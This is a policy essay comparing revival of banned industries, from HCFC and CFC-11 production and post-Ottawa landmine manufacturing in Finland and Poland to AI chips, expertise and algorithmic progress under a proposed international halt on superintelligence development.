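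Producers may be making more HCFC-22 than they report. Making it releases HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product, and global HFC-23 emissions in 2019 were about eight times what reported activity implied. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare SPREADS* lists substantial unreported HCFC-22 production as one possible explanation.

The industry remains large. Developing countries consumed 218,555 tonnes of HCFCs in the latest year covered by the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Between 2014 and 2024 they produced more than they consumed, and the accumulated surplus could supply 1.7 years of consumption at the 2025 limit.

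China's current plan ends the use of HCFC-141b in foam from 2026 and cuts all HCFC production by 97.5 per cent by 2030, according to Climate Cooperation China. Foam makers may therefore face another shortage like the one that seems to have led some of them to return to CFC-11 in 2013. To prevent another return, the plan requires sellers to register and online marketplaces to block unauthorised offers. The raw materials for CFC-11 will still be on the market, so inspections will be a greater obstacle to illegal use than any lack of production equipment.

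## Landmine production after countries left the Ottawa treaty

Five European governments left the Ottawa treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026, ending their bans openly, whereas the foam makers who seem to have gone back to CFC-11 broke the law and hid it. Two of the five are now arranging to produce the mines again, so landmines pass the demand test. They are also a case in which the banned product is simple and its makers have had other work.

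### What the treaty banned and what it left alone

The Ottawa treaty dates from 1997 and took effect in 1999. Its members promise never to use, develop, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the bill for Finland's withdrawal. Anti-personnel mines are munitions placed on, under or near the ground that explode when a person touches them or comes close. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, but may keep a few mines for training in detection and clearance.

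The Ottawa treaty allows mines that only a vehicle can set off and charges that a soldier fires while watching the target. An army can therefore obey the treaty and still lay minefields, and factories can still make these weapons.

Finland joined the Ottawa treaty in 2012 with 1,029,763 banned mines and had destroyed them by 2015, except those it kept for training. It spent about €200 million on replacements, including anti-tank mines, directional charges, night-vision equipment and drones. The government considers the purchases a success but says they could not do everything the old mines did, such as closing off an unwatched area for a long time. Poland signed the treaty in 1997 but ratified it only in 2012, according to Bereziuk's *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, and it destroyed its whole stock. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also gave up the right to make,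 buy or keep such mines.

Finland and Poland were full members of the treaty for less than 14 years, but the break in production may have been much longer. In 1997, EU countries, including Finland, agreed not to make or transfer anti-personnel mines. If Finnish companies complied, they had made none for more than 28 years when Finland left the treaty.

### Leaving within a year

A country can leave the Ottawa treaty by notifying the other members and the United Nations and giving its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the country is at war at that point. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving on 18 March 2025, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave too.

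| Country | Announcement | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The dates on which the Baltic states and Finland gave notice of withdrawal come from Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Poland's date comes from an official notice published by the Sejm, the lower house of its parliament. Estonia's departure date follows from the treaty's six-month notice period.

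These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and few legislators opposed them. The Sejm approved Poland's withdrawal by 413 votes to 15, with three abstentions. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*.

### Whether anyone worried about the cost

The Finnish government did not treat the cost of bringing the mines back as an obstacle. It wrote that leaving the treaty would need no extra money but restoring the mines would, and that the army could estimate the amount only once it prepared to buy them. The government expected to find the money in a defence budget that was rising to 3 per cent of GDP, and it described simple mines as cheap compared with many other weapons against infantry.

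It also cited the short restart time as a reason to withdraw, since mines were among the few weapons the army could bring into service fairly quickly. Soldiers already laid barriers of anti-tank mines, and the army still had its earlier model for adding anti-personnel mines to them. The government expected training to be easy and saw no significant need for extra staff.

Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, argued that the country could not put itself "in a straitjacket" that would stop it defending itself, Notes from Poland reports. Members of parliament probably had no firm price when they voted in June 2025, because in March 2026 the Polish Armament Agency was still collecting the information it needed to plan a purchase. While the bill was in the Senate, a deputy defence minister said there were no current plans to use mines in East Shield, the programme to fortify the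 eastern border (Defence24's *Poland closer to terminate the Ottawa Convention*). The programme now includes them.

Finland decided to leave the treaty because it feared Russia. In a 2012 review, its government called the threat of large-scale military force small, but in the 2024 review it said that Finland must be able to fight a full-scale war lasting years. The Finnish parliament's defence committee pointed to Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine and to neighbouring countries' decisions to leave the treaty (Eduskunta).

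At least in Finland, demand for mines existed long before the withdrawals. The armed forces had not recommended giving the mines up. Parliament received citizens' initiatives for withdrawal in 2022 and 2024 but set both aside because such initiatives cannot be used to end a treaty. In Poland, members of the Sejm including Krzysztof Bosak proposed withdrawal in July 2024 (Sejm's *o wypowiedzeniu Konwencji o zakazie użycia, składowania, produkcji i przekazywania min przeciwpiechotnych* (2024)), ten months before the government introduced its own bill. The mines' supporters were waiting for other politicians to share their view of the threat, and there is no sign that the state of the factories held them back.

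### The objections

The treaty's defenders object mainly to the harm mines do to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) says the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk, and 101 Nobel laureates appealed to members to uphold the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) cites that year's Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, which found that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. In Finland's public consultation, opponents of withdrawal also called the government's reasons insufficient and criticised it for keeping its studies secret (Finnish Government, 2025).

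The Finnish government replied that the mines would stay in storage in peacetime, apart from some used for training, and that another treaty still limits how Finland may use them. The army says it would record where it laid mines and remove them after a war. These promises answer part of the objection, but Finland wants the mines for a long war, when recording and clearing them is difficult.

Finland's government conceded that leaving a humanitarian treaty was highly exceptional, could harm the country's reputation and might encourage others to abandon arms control agreements. It took these concerns more seriously than the price of the mines. Japan had also worried about its reputation when it considered leaving the whaling commission, and waited decades to leave, but Finland judged the military threat more important.

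Stigma may still keep the ban in force elsewhere. The treaty has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, says the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". But many of the remaining members face no threat like Finland's, so their staying in the treaty is weak evidence that they would stay if they faced one.

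### From the law to the production line

Eleven days after Poland left the treaty, its Armament Agency was seeking information on buying 14.7 million combat mines and 1.47 million training mines, with deliveries between 2026 and 2028. The combat mines would comprise 5 million directional mines, 4.5 million that jump into the air before exploding, 3 million other fragmentation mines and 2.2 million that explode under pressure. These quantities come from a market consultation, not an order. MILMAG's *Defence & Space* reports that by 2 April eleven companies or partnerships had expressed interest, including one with a partner in Estonia.

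At an arms fair in September, a Polish military research institute showed a new tripwire mine, the MOD-26, developed with the companies Wifama and Niewiadów. It scatters 400 metal balls and can kill within ten metres. Its designers adapted it from a signal mine that fires a flare when somebody catches the wire, so the trigger had remained in use in a harmless product. A retired officer at the institute said that both the mine and its production line were ready (Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy. "Setki latających kulek* (2026)). He was promoting the mine, but the Landmine Monitor also expects that Polish production could begin "as early as the end of 2026", according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

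Finland is moving more slowly. Its army aims to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and have production running by 2028, and considers about six Finnish companies capable of making the mines. Finland plans to buy a million mines, roughly as many as it destroyed, for about €100 million. The army wants two types, one triggered by a tripwire and one by pressure, and used similar mines before 2012 (Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*).

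| Step | Poland | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal announced | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Withdrawal took effect | February 2026 | January 2026 |
| First production | End of 2026 at the earliest | 2028 (planned) |
| Full quantity delivered | 2028 (sought) | 2030s (planned) |

Withdrawing from the treaty took nine to eleven months. If production starts on schedule, Poland will be making mines less than two years after announcing its withdrawal, and Finland about three years after. Filling the stockpiles will take several more years. Starting production therefore takes longer than withdrawing, but much less time than the decade or more the United States needs to restore plutonium pit production.

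Finland's schedule for producing landmines has slipped. In 2025 officials hoped to start production in 2026, and the companies Nammo Lapua, Insta and Raikka told parliament's defence committee they were interested (Avaz's *Finska i Litvanija planiraju pokretanje proizvodnje protivpješadijskih mina*). In January 2026 the Defence Forces expected the first new mines during 2027, according to Gamereactor's *Finland to acquire landmines and begin military training after treaty exit*. Lost capacity may explain part of the delay, since Finland still has to develop the mines. But the army had not invited bids by October 2026, so no manufacturer was yet late with an order.

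According to European Pravda's *Фінляндія планує угоду щодо закупівлі мільйона протипіхотних мін* (2026), the Finnish army plans no subsidies for new production lines. Companies would have to recover their costs from the Finnish order and from exports, and no foreign buyer has yet asked for mines. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, named Poland and the Baltic states as possible customers, but Polish officials have talked of exporting mines to their own allies.

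Finland can't easily avoid the wait by importing mines, because many of its defence partners still belong to the treaty and aren't allowed to sell them. A country that leaves an international ban may therefore be unable to buy from its usual suppliers, even if its own industry has survived. Some countries outside the treaty, including South Korea and India, appear to have kept active production capacity (Landmine Monitor (2025)).

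Ukraine, which joined the treaty in 2005, began making anti-personnel mines without leaving it, and has found production easier than legal withdrawal. Under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the fighting ends, so Ukraine tried to suspend its membership instead. The Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine is using and making the mines, some of them 3D-printed.

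### The mine makers that stayed in business

Poland's mine industry never had to close, because the army kept buying anti-tank mines. The state-owned company Belma, in Bydgoszcz, has worked on mines, fuses and explosive charges for the Polish army for 75 years. In Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*, its head, Jarosław Zakrzewski, says Belma has increased its capacity for anti-tank weapons 35-fold. He also claims that it is self-sufficient in components, while most of its rivals buy theirs abroad and could not supply the army if the borders closed. He was competing for the contract and had reason to exaggerate both claims, but other evidence also indicates that the factory is busy.

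In April 2026 Belma signed a framework agreement for 360,000 anti-tank mines worth about 3.4 billion zloty, with deliveries from 2027 to 2029 (Portal Obronny's *Miliardowy kontrakt na miny narzutowe dla Wojska Polskiego. BELMA z kontraktem*). The binding part covers 60,000 mines for 600 million zloty (Geekweek Interia's *Wróg nie przejdzie. Setki tysięcy min trafi do polskiej armii. Umowa podpisana*). A state fund is giving the company 311 million zloty to expand by 2028, including 10,000 square metres of production space for special munitions such as anti-tank mines (Portal Obronny's *BELMA zwielokrotni produkcję min przeciwpancernych*). All of this would have been legal if Poland had stayed in the treaty.

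Germany, which remains in the Ottawa treaty, plans to spend nearly €1.4 billion on anti-tank mines that a person cannot set off. Dynamit Nobel Defence will supply them, with deliveries expected from 2028, according to Defence24's *1.4 billion euros for new anti-tank mines*. A country can therefore keep a substantial mine industry while obeying the treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines.

Poland and Finland still have to replace much of what they gave up. They need new stocks, new or adapted designs, and production lines for very large numbers of cheap mines. Poland wants almost 5 million anti-personnel mines a year, about forty times the yearly number of anti-tank mines in Belma's framework agreement. If Poland misses its target, the size of the order will be at least as likely a cause as lost expertise.

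The anti-personnel mines are much simpler and cheaper than anti-tank mines, however. Belma's MN-123 anti-tank mine has a charge that fires in two directions, a fuse that a vehicle can set off by passing overhead without touching it, and a programmable self-destruct timer. It costs about 10,000 zloty, more than twenty times the €100 that Finland expects to pay for each anti-personnel mine. The mine makers had therefore kept practising on the harder product, while workers in British gun factories had made 6-inch guns and then struggled with 14-inch ones. This may be why permitted work preserved more useful skill in mine making than in gun making.

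The explosives and detonators in anti-personnel mines have other military uses, much as the raw materials for CFC-11 had other chemical uses. Under Finland's plan, for example, separate companies could supply the detonators and the explosive filling. In the cost model, the shared-use fraction s is high, and R, the cost of rebuilding everything, is low to begin with. Finland expects to pay €100 million for its new mines, half of what it spent on replacing the old ones, even before adjusting for inflation.

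About 25 years after the treaty took effect, lost industrial capacity was a small obstacle for governments that wanted antipersonnel mines again. But these mines are simple weapons and their makers still had customers, so this case would be a poor guide to a ban on something as difficult to make as a plutonium pit.

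## AI chips and chip factories under a long halt

AI chips are among the hardest products to manufacture, whereas landmines are among the simplest that an arms factory makes, so if a halt to AI development destroyed the industry behind the chips, rebuilding it could take much longer than restarting mine production. But chip makers, like mine makers, also make other products, and they could keep most of that business during a halt. No government has halted AI development, so there is no past case to which the demand test can be applied. There is only a detailed proposal and some evidence about how the hardware ages.

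### What the draft agreement would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation. It sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

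The draft treats training, which builds an AI model, very differently from inference, which runs a finished one. It limits training by the number of operations, or individual calculations, the chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free of oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval, inspectors and approved methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. Owners of models above the limit could keep running them, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. Regulators could also exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

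To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place it in a declared, monitored facility. The owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, so the draft would not require this of smaller clusters.

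Factories could continue making AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory to its installation in a data centre. They would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction. The agreement's executive council, at first just the United States and China, could cap yearly production at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest expansion.

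### Why permitted inference keeps the hardware in use

Training an AI model and running it, which is called inference, can use the same chips. A company trains a model once but needs chips every time somebody uses it, so *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. If training stopped, companies would still need chips for inference. GATE starts from the assumption that the computation available for running AI systems in 2025 was about 200 times what the largest training run had used. That figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, and companies also use many chips for smaller training runs and experiments, some of which a halt would end.

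Data centres also have customers outside AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, report that the big cloud companies sell computing power for training and inference alongside ordinary services such as web hosting and databases, which probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. AI data centres and ordinary ones are not fully interchangeable, because AI chips need more power, better cooling and faster networks than ordinary servers. But inference needs much of this equipment too.

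In the cost model, the shared-use fraction s for AI hardware would therefore be close to 1. The main exception is the fast network that joins thousands of chips for a large training run. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) explained that groups of chips exchange model updates at every step of training, whereas inference needs very little communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore permit inference and hinder training by slowing the connections. A government that wanted to resume training would presumably need months rather than years to restore them. Better methods of training across slow connections could also make the restriction useless.

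All this assumes that inference is safe to permit. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but they would want controls on inference too if somebody had already trained a dangerous model. The draft also requires owners to switch chips off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. AI models have become considerably more capable since then, so a halt agreed now might have to restrict some inference, leaving less permitted work for the hardware.

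### How long chips last

AI chips wear out in use, unlike an armour works, which decayed because nobody used it. The stock of chips therefore shrinks unless owners keep buying replacements. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware decays at a rate of 0.3 a year, based on a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *GATE*, Titan's 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed. Some failed much earlier than expected, while the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years.

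The rate of 0.3 is rough. One failure every 2.8 years is about 0.36 a year. The replacements' better record suggests that problems with the original processors lowered the 2.8-year average, but the replacements' figure of "more than three years" is probably a projection, because Titan had shut down by the end of 2019. Titan's processors are also much older than the H100, and newer chips may fail at a different rate.

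The table shows the share of chips that would survive without replacement, based on the cost model's decay formula, e^(−dt). For comparison, it also includes a slower decay rate of 0.1, which would mean an average chip life of ten years.

| Years without replacement | Surviving at 0.1 a year | At 0.3 | At 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

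Experience in France suggests slower decay than Titan's. The national research centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer keeps its processors busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more years (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*). At a decay rate of 0.3, only about 17 per cent would still work after six years, so either the centre replaces many failed processors or its processors fail much less often than Titan's did. This practice comes from earlier equipment, since Jean Zay's H100s arrived only in 2024, and the ten-year life used in the paper's calculations is an assumption.

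Chips switched off during a halt would probably last longer than chips in constant use. A government that ordered owners to power down their chips without destroying them might end up preserving them, much as Iceland's whalers preserved the catcher boats they laid up for years.

### Failure and obsolescence

Owners often replace AI chips that still work, because newer ones do more calculations for the same money and electricity. GATE says its 0.3 rate reflects this obsolescence as well as physical wear, but calculates it from failures alone. The distinction matters for a halt because a chip that has lost most of its market value can still train a model, and a government in a hurry to resume would care more about how many chips worked than about their resale value.

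Chips would also become obsolete more slowly under a halt, because the draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. With few improved models to buy, owners would have good reason to run their old chips until they failed.

This would reduce orders for new chips even if inference continued. Suppose data centres own 100 chips, 30 of them fail each year, and companies have been doubling their stock annually. Before the halt, they buy 130 chips a year, 30 to replace failures and 100 to expand. If the halt holds the stock constant, they buy only the 30 replacements, a fall of more than three quarters. If only 10 fail each year, purchases fall from 110 to 10. Growing demand for inference would make the fall smaller, unless the executive council capped production. Permitted inference would therefore let chip makers keep using their skills but might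 not keep all their factories open.

Even a badly depleted stock of chips would be useful for training, and losing 95 per cent of them would delay a determined government by less than a year. Scaling up the draft's estimate for 16 H100s suggests that a data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the banned level, in about 12 days. If the owner replaced nothing for ten years and the chips decayed at a rate of 0.3 a year, the 5,000 survivors would need about eight months for the same run, assuming that the network and power supply still worked.

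### Which parts of the supply chain would shrink

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. It uses lithography machines, which print the circuits with light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced ones. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data very quickly. Packaging plants join the memory to the processor, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished units into servers. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, though China has its own emerging supply chain.

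The table sorts these parts by how much work they have outside AI. The last column is a judgement, because how much each part would shrink, if at all, would depend on how much of its business comes from AI.

| Part | Other work | Likely effect if AI orders fell |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Equipment for other advanced chip factories | Lower sales, continued production |
| General chip factories | Phone and computer chips | Spare capacity, most skills kept |
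| Server assembly | Ordinary servers | Smaller orders |
| Advanced packaging | Some other high-performance chips | Large contraction |
| High-bandwidth memory | Little outside AI and scientific computing | Lines close or switch to ordinary memory |
| AI chip design | Design of other chips | Teams break up |

Like British gunmakers, firms that lost their AI business could keep related skills but still find it hard to return. A memory company that went back to ordinary products would still know how to make memory, but it might get out of practice at stacking it for AI chips.

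Under MIRI's draft, however, replacement chips for inference would need the same memory and packaging as chips for training. The production lines for both would shrink but not close, and their staff would keep practising on existing designs. Chip designers would lose more practice, because the draft restricts their work directly, regardless of demand.

### The case for dismantling the industry

The loss would be far greater if governments deliberately destroyed this capacity. Scher and colleagues write that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country "might take a decade or more" to build the infrastructure it needed. They raise this as an objection to their own plan, which would leave the chips and the supply chain in place.

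The objection concerns breakout time, the time a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. If a country has chips running inference and decides to train a superintelligence, it can expel the inspectors and start almost at once. Other governments must then notice, agree on a response and stop the project before it finishes. If the chips and factories no longer exist, the country must first build an industry, which is slow and hard to hide. Other governments could spend years on diplomacy and sanctions before they had to consider force.

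Destroying chip capacity would also make the ban harder to end openly, because a government would have to pay for a decade of rebuilding before seeing any results. Carpinelli and colleagues note that an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs specialised know-how that is hard to replicate. A country leaving a worldwide ban on AI chips might also find that nobody could sell it a lithography machine.

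The estimate of a decade is plausible, but the draft gives no calculation for it. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. Those builders could buy machines and hire experienced engineers. Rebuilding would take much longer only if the equipment makers and general chip factories had also disappeared. If governments scrapped only AI chips and the specialised memory and packaging lines, the surviving factories could make new processors while other companies rebuilt those lines, which would probably take a few years. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms would not greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

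Removing the whole supply chain would harm many people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. The plants that make AI processors also make smartphone chips, and ordinary cloud services need new servers. Hospitals and companies would lose the AI models they use today. A narrower policy would end production of AI chips but keep general chip factories running. MIRI's draft mentions this as a fallback if inspectors cannot track new chips. Existing AI chips would then wear out, perhaps within ten or twenty years, but restarting production would take much less than a decade.

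Owners would also want compensation. Governments paid chemical companies to dismantle their CFC plants, but the AI industry is much larger. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion in annual sales when the Montreal Protocol was adopted, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025, though sales and share values are not directly comparable. *GATE* puts spending on AI computing hardware at roughly $200 billion in 2024, so buying back even that one year's hardware would cost far more than the whole CFC programme.

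A long halt would also hurt the wider economy. In the first quarter of 2025, private fixed investment in the United States grew at an annual rate of 7.1 per cent. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute 7.6 percentage points to computing equipment and software, which means that all other investment together shrank slightly. But computing equipment and software include much more than AI, and the United States imports much of the hardware, so the loss to its economy would be smaller than these figures suggest.

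### Why MIRI would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues conclude that a longer breakout time does not clearly justify shutting off every AI chip. They think inspectors can track the chips and check how owners use them, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Access to chips would also be a reason to join the agreement, because only members could own large clusters or buy new chips. A halt that took away services people already used would probably face more pressure for repeal, because people would still want those services long after the industry had gone.

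The draft includes other measures meant to give some of the protection that lost capacity would provide. Chips would be gathered in known places, where other governments could disable them more easily. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the unanimous approval of the executive council, while sales of chips between members would normally go ahead. The drafters consider the equipment more dangerous because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave with it.

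A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The drafters say this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in past treaties. Poland still had its munitions factories when it left the Ottawa treaty, but a country leaving this agreement would lose its capacity before it left, however short the halt had been.

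The rule works only if the departing country obeys it or others can force it to. The drafters note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest two stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop built-in chip controls that could resist tampering by a capable state. Until then, if either the United States or China refused to give up its chips, the other would have to disable them or accept that the halt was over.

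## AI expertise and algorithms under a long halt

MIRI's draft agreement would take the chips from any country that withdrew, but the country would keep whatever its researchers knew. Some of that knowledge could fade during a long halt, and some could grow. If researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer calculations, the halt would get easier to end every year.

### Papers, code and model weights

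Published papers are the most durable form of AI knowledge, because so many people hold copies that no government could recall them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has been public since 2017, and a student can program one from a textbook.

Code needs more upkeep, since programs stop working when the chips and software underneath them change. Companies would still run existing models under MIRI's draft, so engineers would maintain much of this code. Nobody would have a reason to maintain code that serves only very large training runs, but a programmer could probably update it decades later. Unpublished code is easier to lose, because the company that owns it might shut down or delete the code. Even so, AI companies leave a much fuller record than the makers of Fogbank did, because the instructions a computer follows during a training run describe most of the process.

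Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, hardly decay. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, on different chips and as saved checkpoints. Barnett, who works at MIRI, says that verifying the deletion of weights is an unsolved problem, so a government that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it to a rival.

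The weights also preserve most of what a company paid for in developing a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. A government that ended a halt could therefore start from the best old model instead of training a new one from scratch.

### What training teams know

A halt could do more damage to tacit knowledge. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team has to choose the data and settings, notice problems and decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. People learn much of this from previous runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, but doesn't estimate how much better.

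No one seems to have measured how quickly training teams lose this skill. If they forgot as fast as the aircraft workers Benkard studied, they would keep less than 1 per cent of their experience after ten years. They would probably forget more slowly, because much of their practice is already in code.

Restarting AI development after a long halt might not take very long. DeepSeek started in 2023 and released its V3 model at the end of 2024, and the model's paper lists 199 authors. DeepSeek could study other companies' publications and hire from a busy industry, and its parent company already owned chips. A team that started after a twenty-year halt would have the publications but few experienced people to hire. It would presumably need longer than DeepSeek did, though years seem more likely than decades.

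Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models. Because some companies don't publish lists of contributors, they also estimated the technical staff of the top companies, at about 5,000. They think the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds, but many more people know part of the work.

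| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

A group of a few hundred could eventually disappear through retirement, as America's nuclear testers nearly have. But AI researchers tend to be young, so many would still be working when a twenty-year halt ended, even if they were badly out of practice. The larger groups could supply recruits.

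Permitted work would also keep some people in practice. The draft allows supervised training up to 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek used only about four times as much to train R1, a model close to the best of early 2025. Teams could continue to train fairly large models, though only with approved methods. They would get no practice at coordinating the much larger runs that produce the leading models.

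### Skill stored in software

AI models now do part of the work of AI research, so some of the field's skill no longer depends on people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic benefits commercially from both and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second.

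An independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude models unpublished research questions from two projects. The models did all the engineering, but the original projects' researchers rejected both results. The models seem to have learned more of the field's engineering skill than of its judgement about which results to trust.

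During a long halt, an AI model would preserve expertise that, in nuclear weapons programs, is lost when designers retire. A government could store a model for thirty years and then use it to write training code, monitor training runs for faults and teach new engineers. The uninvention argument is therefore much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Governments could forbid people to use models for AI research during the halt. Barnett classes any model that could substantially help to develop a dangerous one as "catastrophically dangerous" itself, and would have inspectors monitor how people run it, even on small clusters. That would prevent people from using the models' research skills, but those skills would still be in the weights when the halt ended.

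### The research MIRI would restrict

AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Scher and colleagues would limit both. Along with the work on chips, their draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into training across scattered clusters that inspectors don't monitor. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

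A new international body would divide restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to stop prohibited research on their territory and could not fund, supervise, teach or publish it. Of these limits, the ban on teaching could affect tacit knowledge most, because experienced researchers could not legally train successors in the prohibited fields.

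To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some former AI companies. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The small number of leading researchers makes monitoring more practical. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

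They cite the International Science and Technology Center as an encouraging precedent for finding the researchers other jobs. Governments set it up in 1994 to employ former Soviet nuclear researchers on peaceful projects, so that they had less reason to sell their skills. A similar programme for AI would reduce the risk of secret projects, but it would also keep some of the specialists in practice. A government that wanted the skills to fade would have to accept that more experts would be unemployed and have a reason to sell what they know.

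Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress before a halt "almost impossible" to reverse, and the spread of AI chips difficult to reverse. Leading companies still publish research on training across distant clusters, which would make a later halt harder to enforce.

### How ending a halt could get cheaper

Algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate. Another invention like it could undermine a halt with little warning.

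This progress can outweigh the loss of chips. At the failure rate assumed in *GATE*, 74 per cent of chips survive each year if nobody replaces those that fail. If efficiency triples over the same year, the surviving chips can do about 2.2 times (0.74 × 3) as much useful training as the whole stock could a year earlier. This effective training capacity shrinks only if efficiency grows by a factor of less than about 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74) a year.

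| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly change in effective capacity | Effective capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 0.74 | 5% of the original |
| × 1.2 | × 0.89 | 31% of the original |
| × 1.35 | × 1.00 | Unchanged |
| × 1.5 | × 1.11 | 2.9 times the original |
| × 3 | × 2.2 | About 2,900 times the original |

The bottom row is not a forecast for a halt, because the estimates of algorithmic progress come from a growing field in which companies spend heavily on researchers and experiments. A halt would remove much of that money and make many of the experiments illegal. AI Impacts also points out that some improvements in method become possible, or worth using, only in larger models. Progress would certainly slow, and with well-enforced research limits it might well fall below 1.35 times a year.

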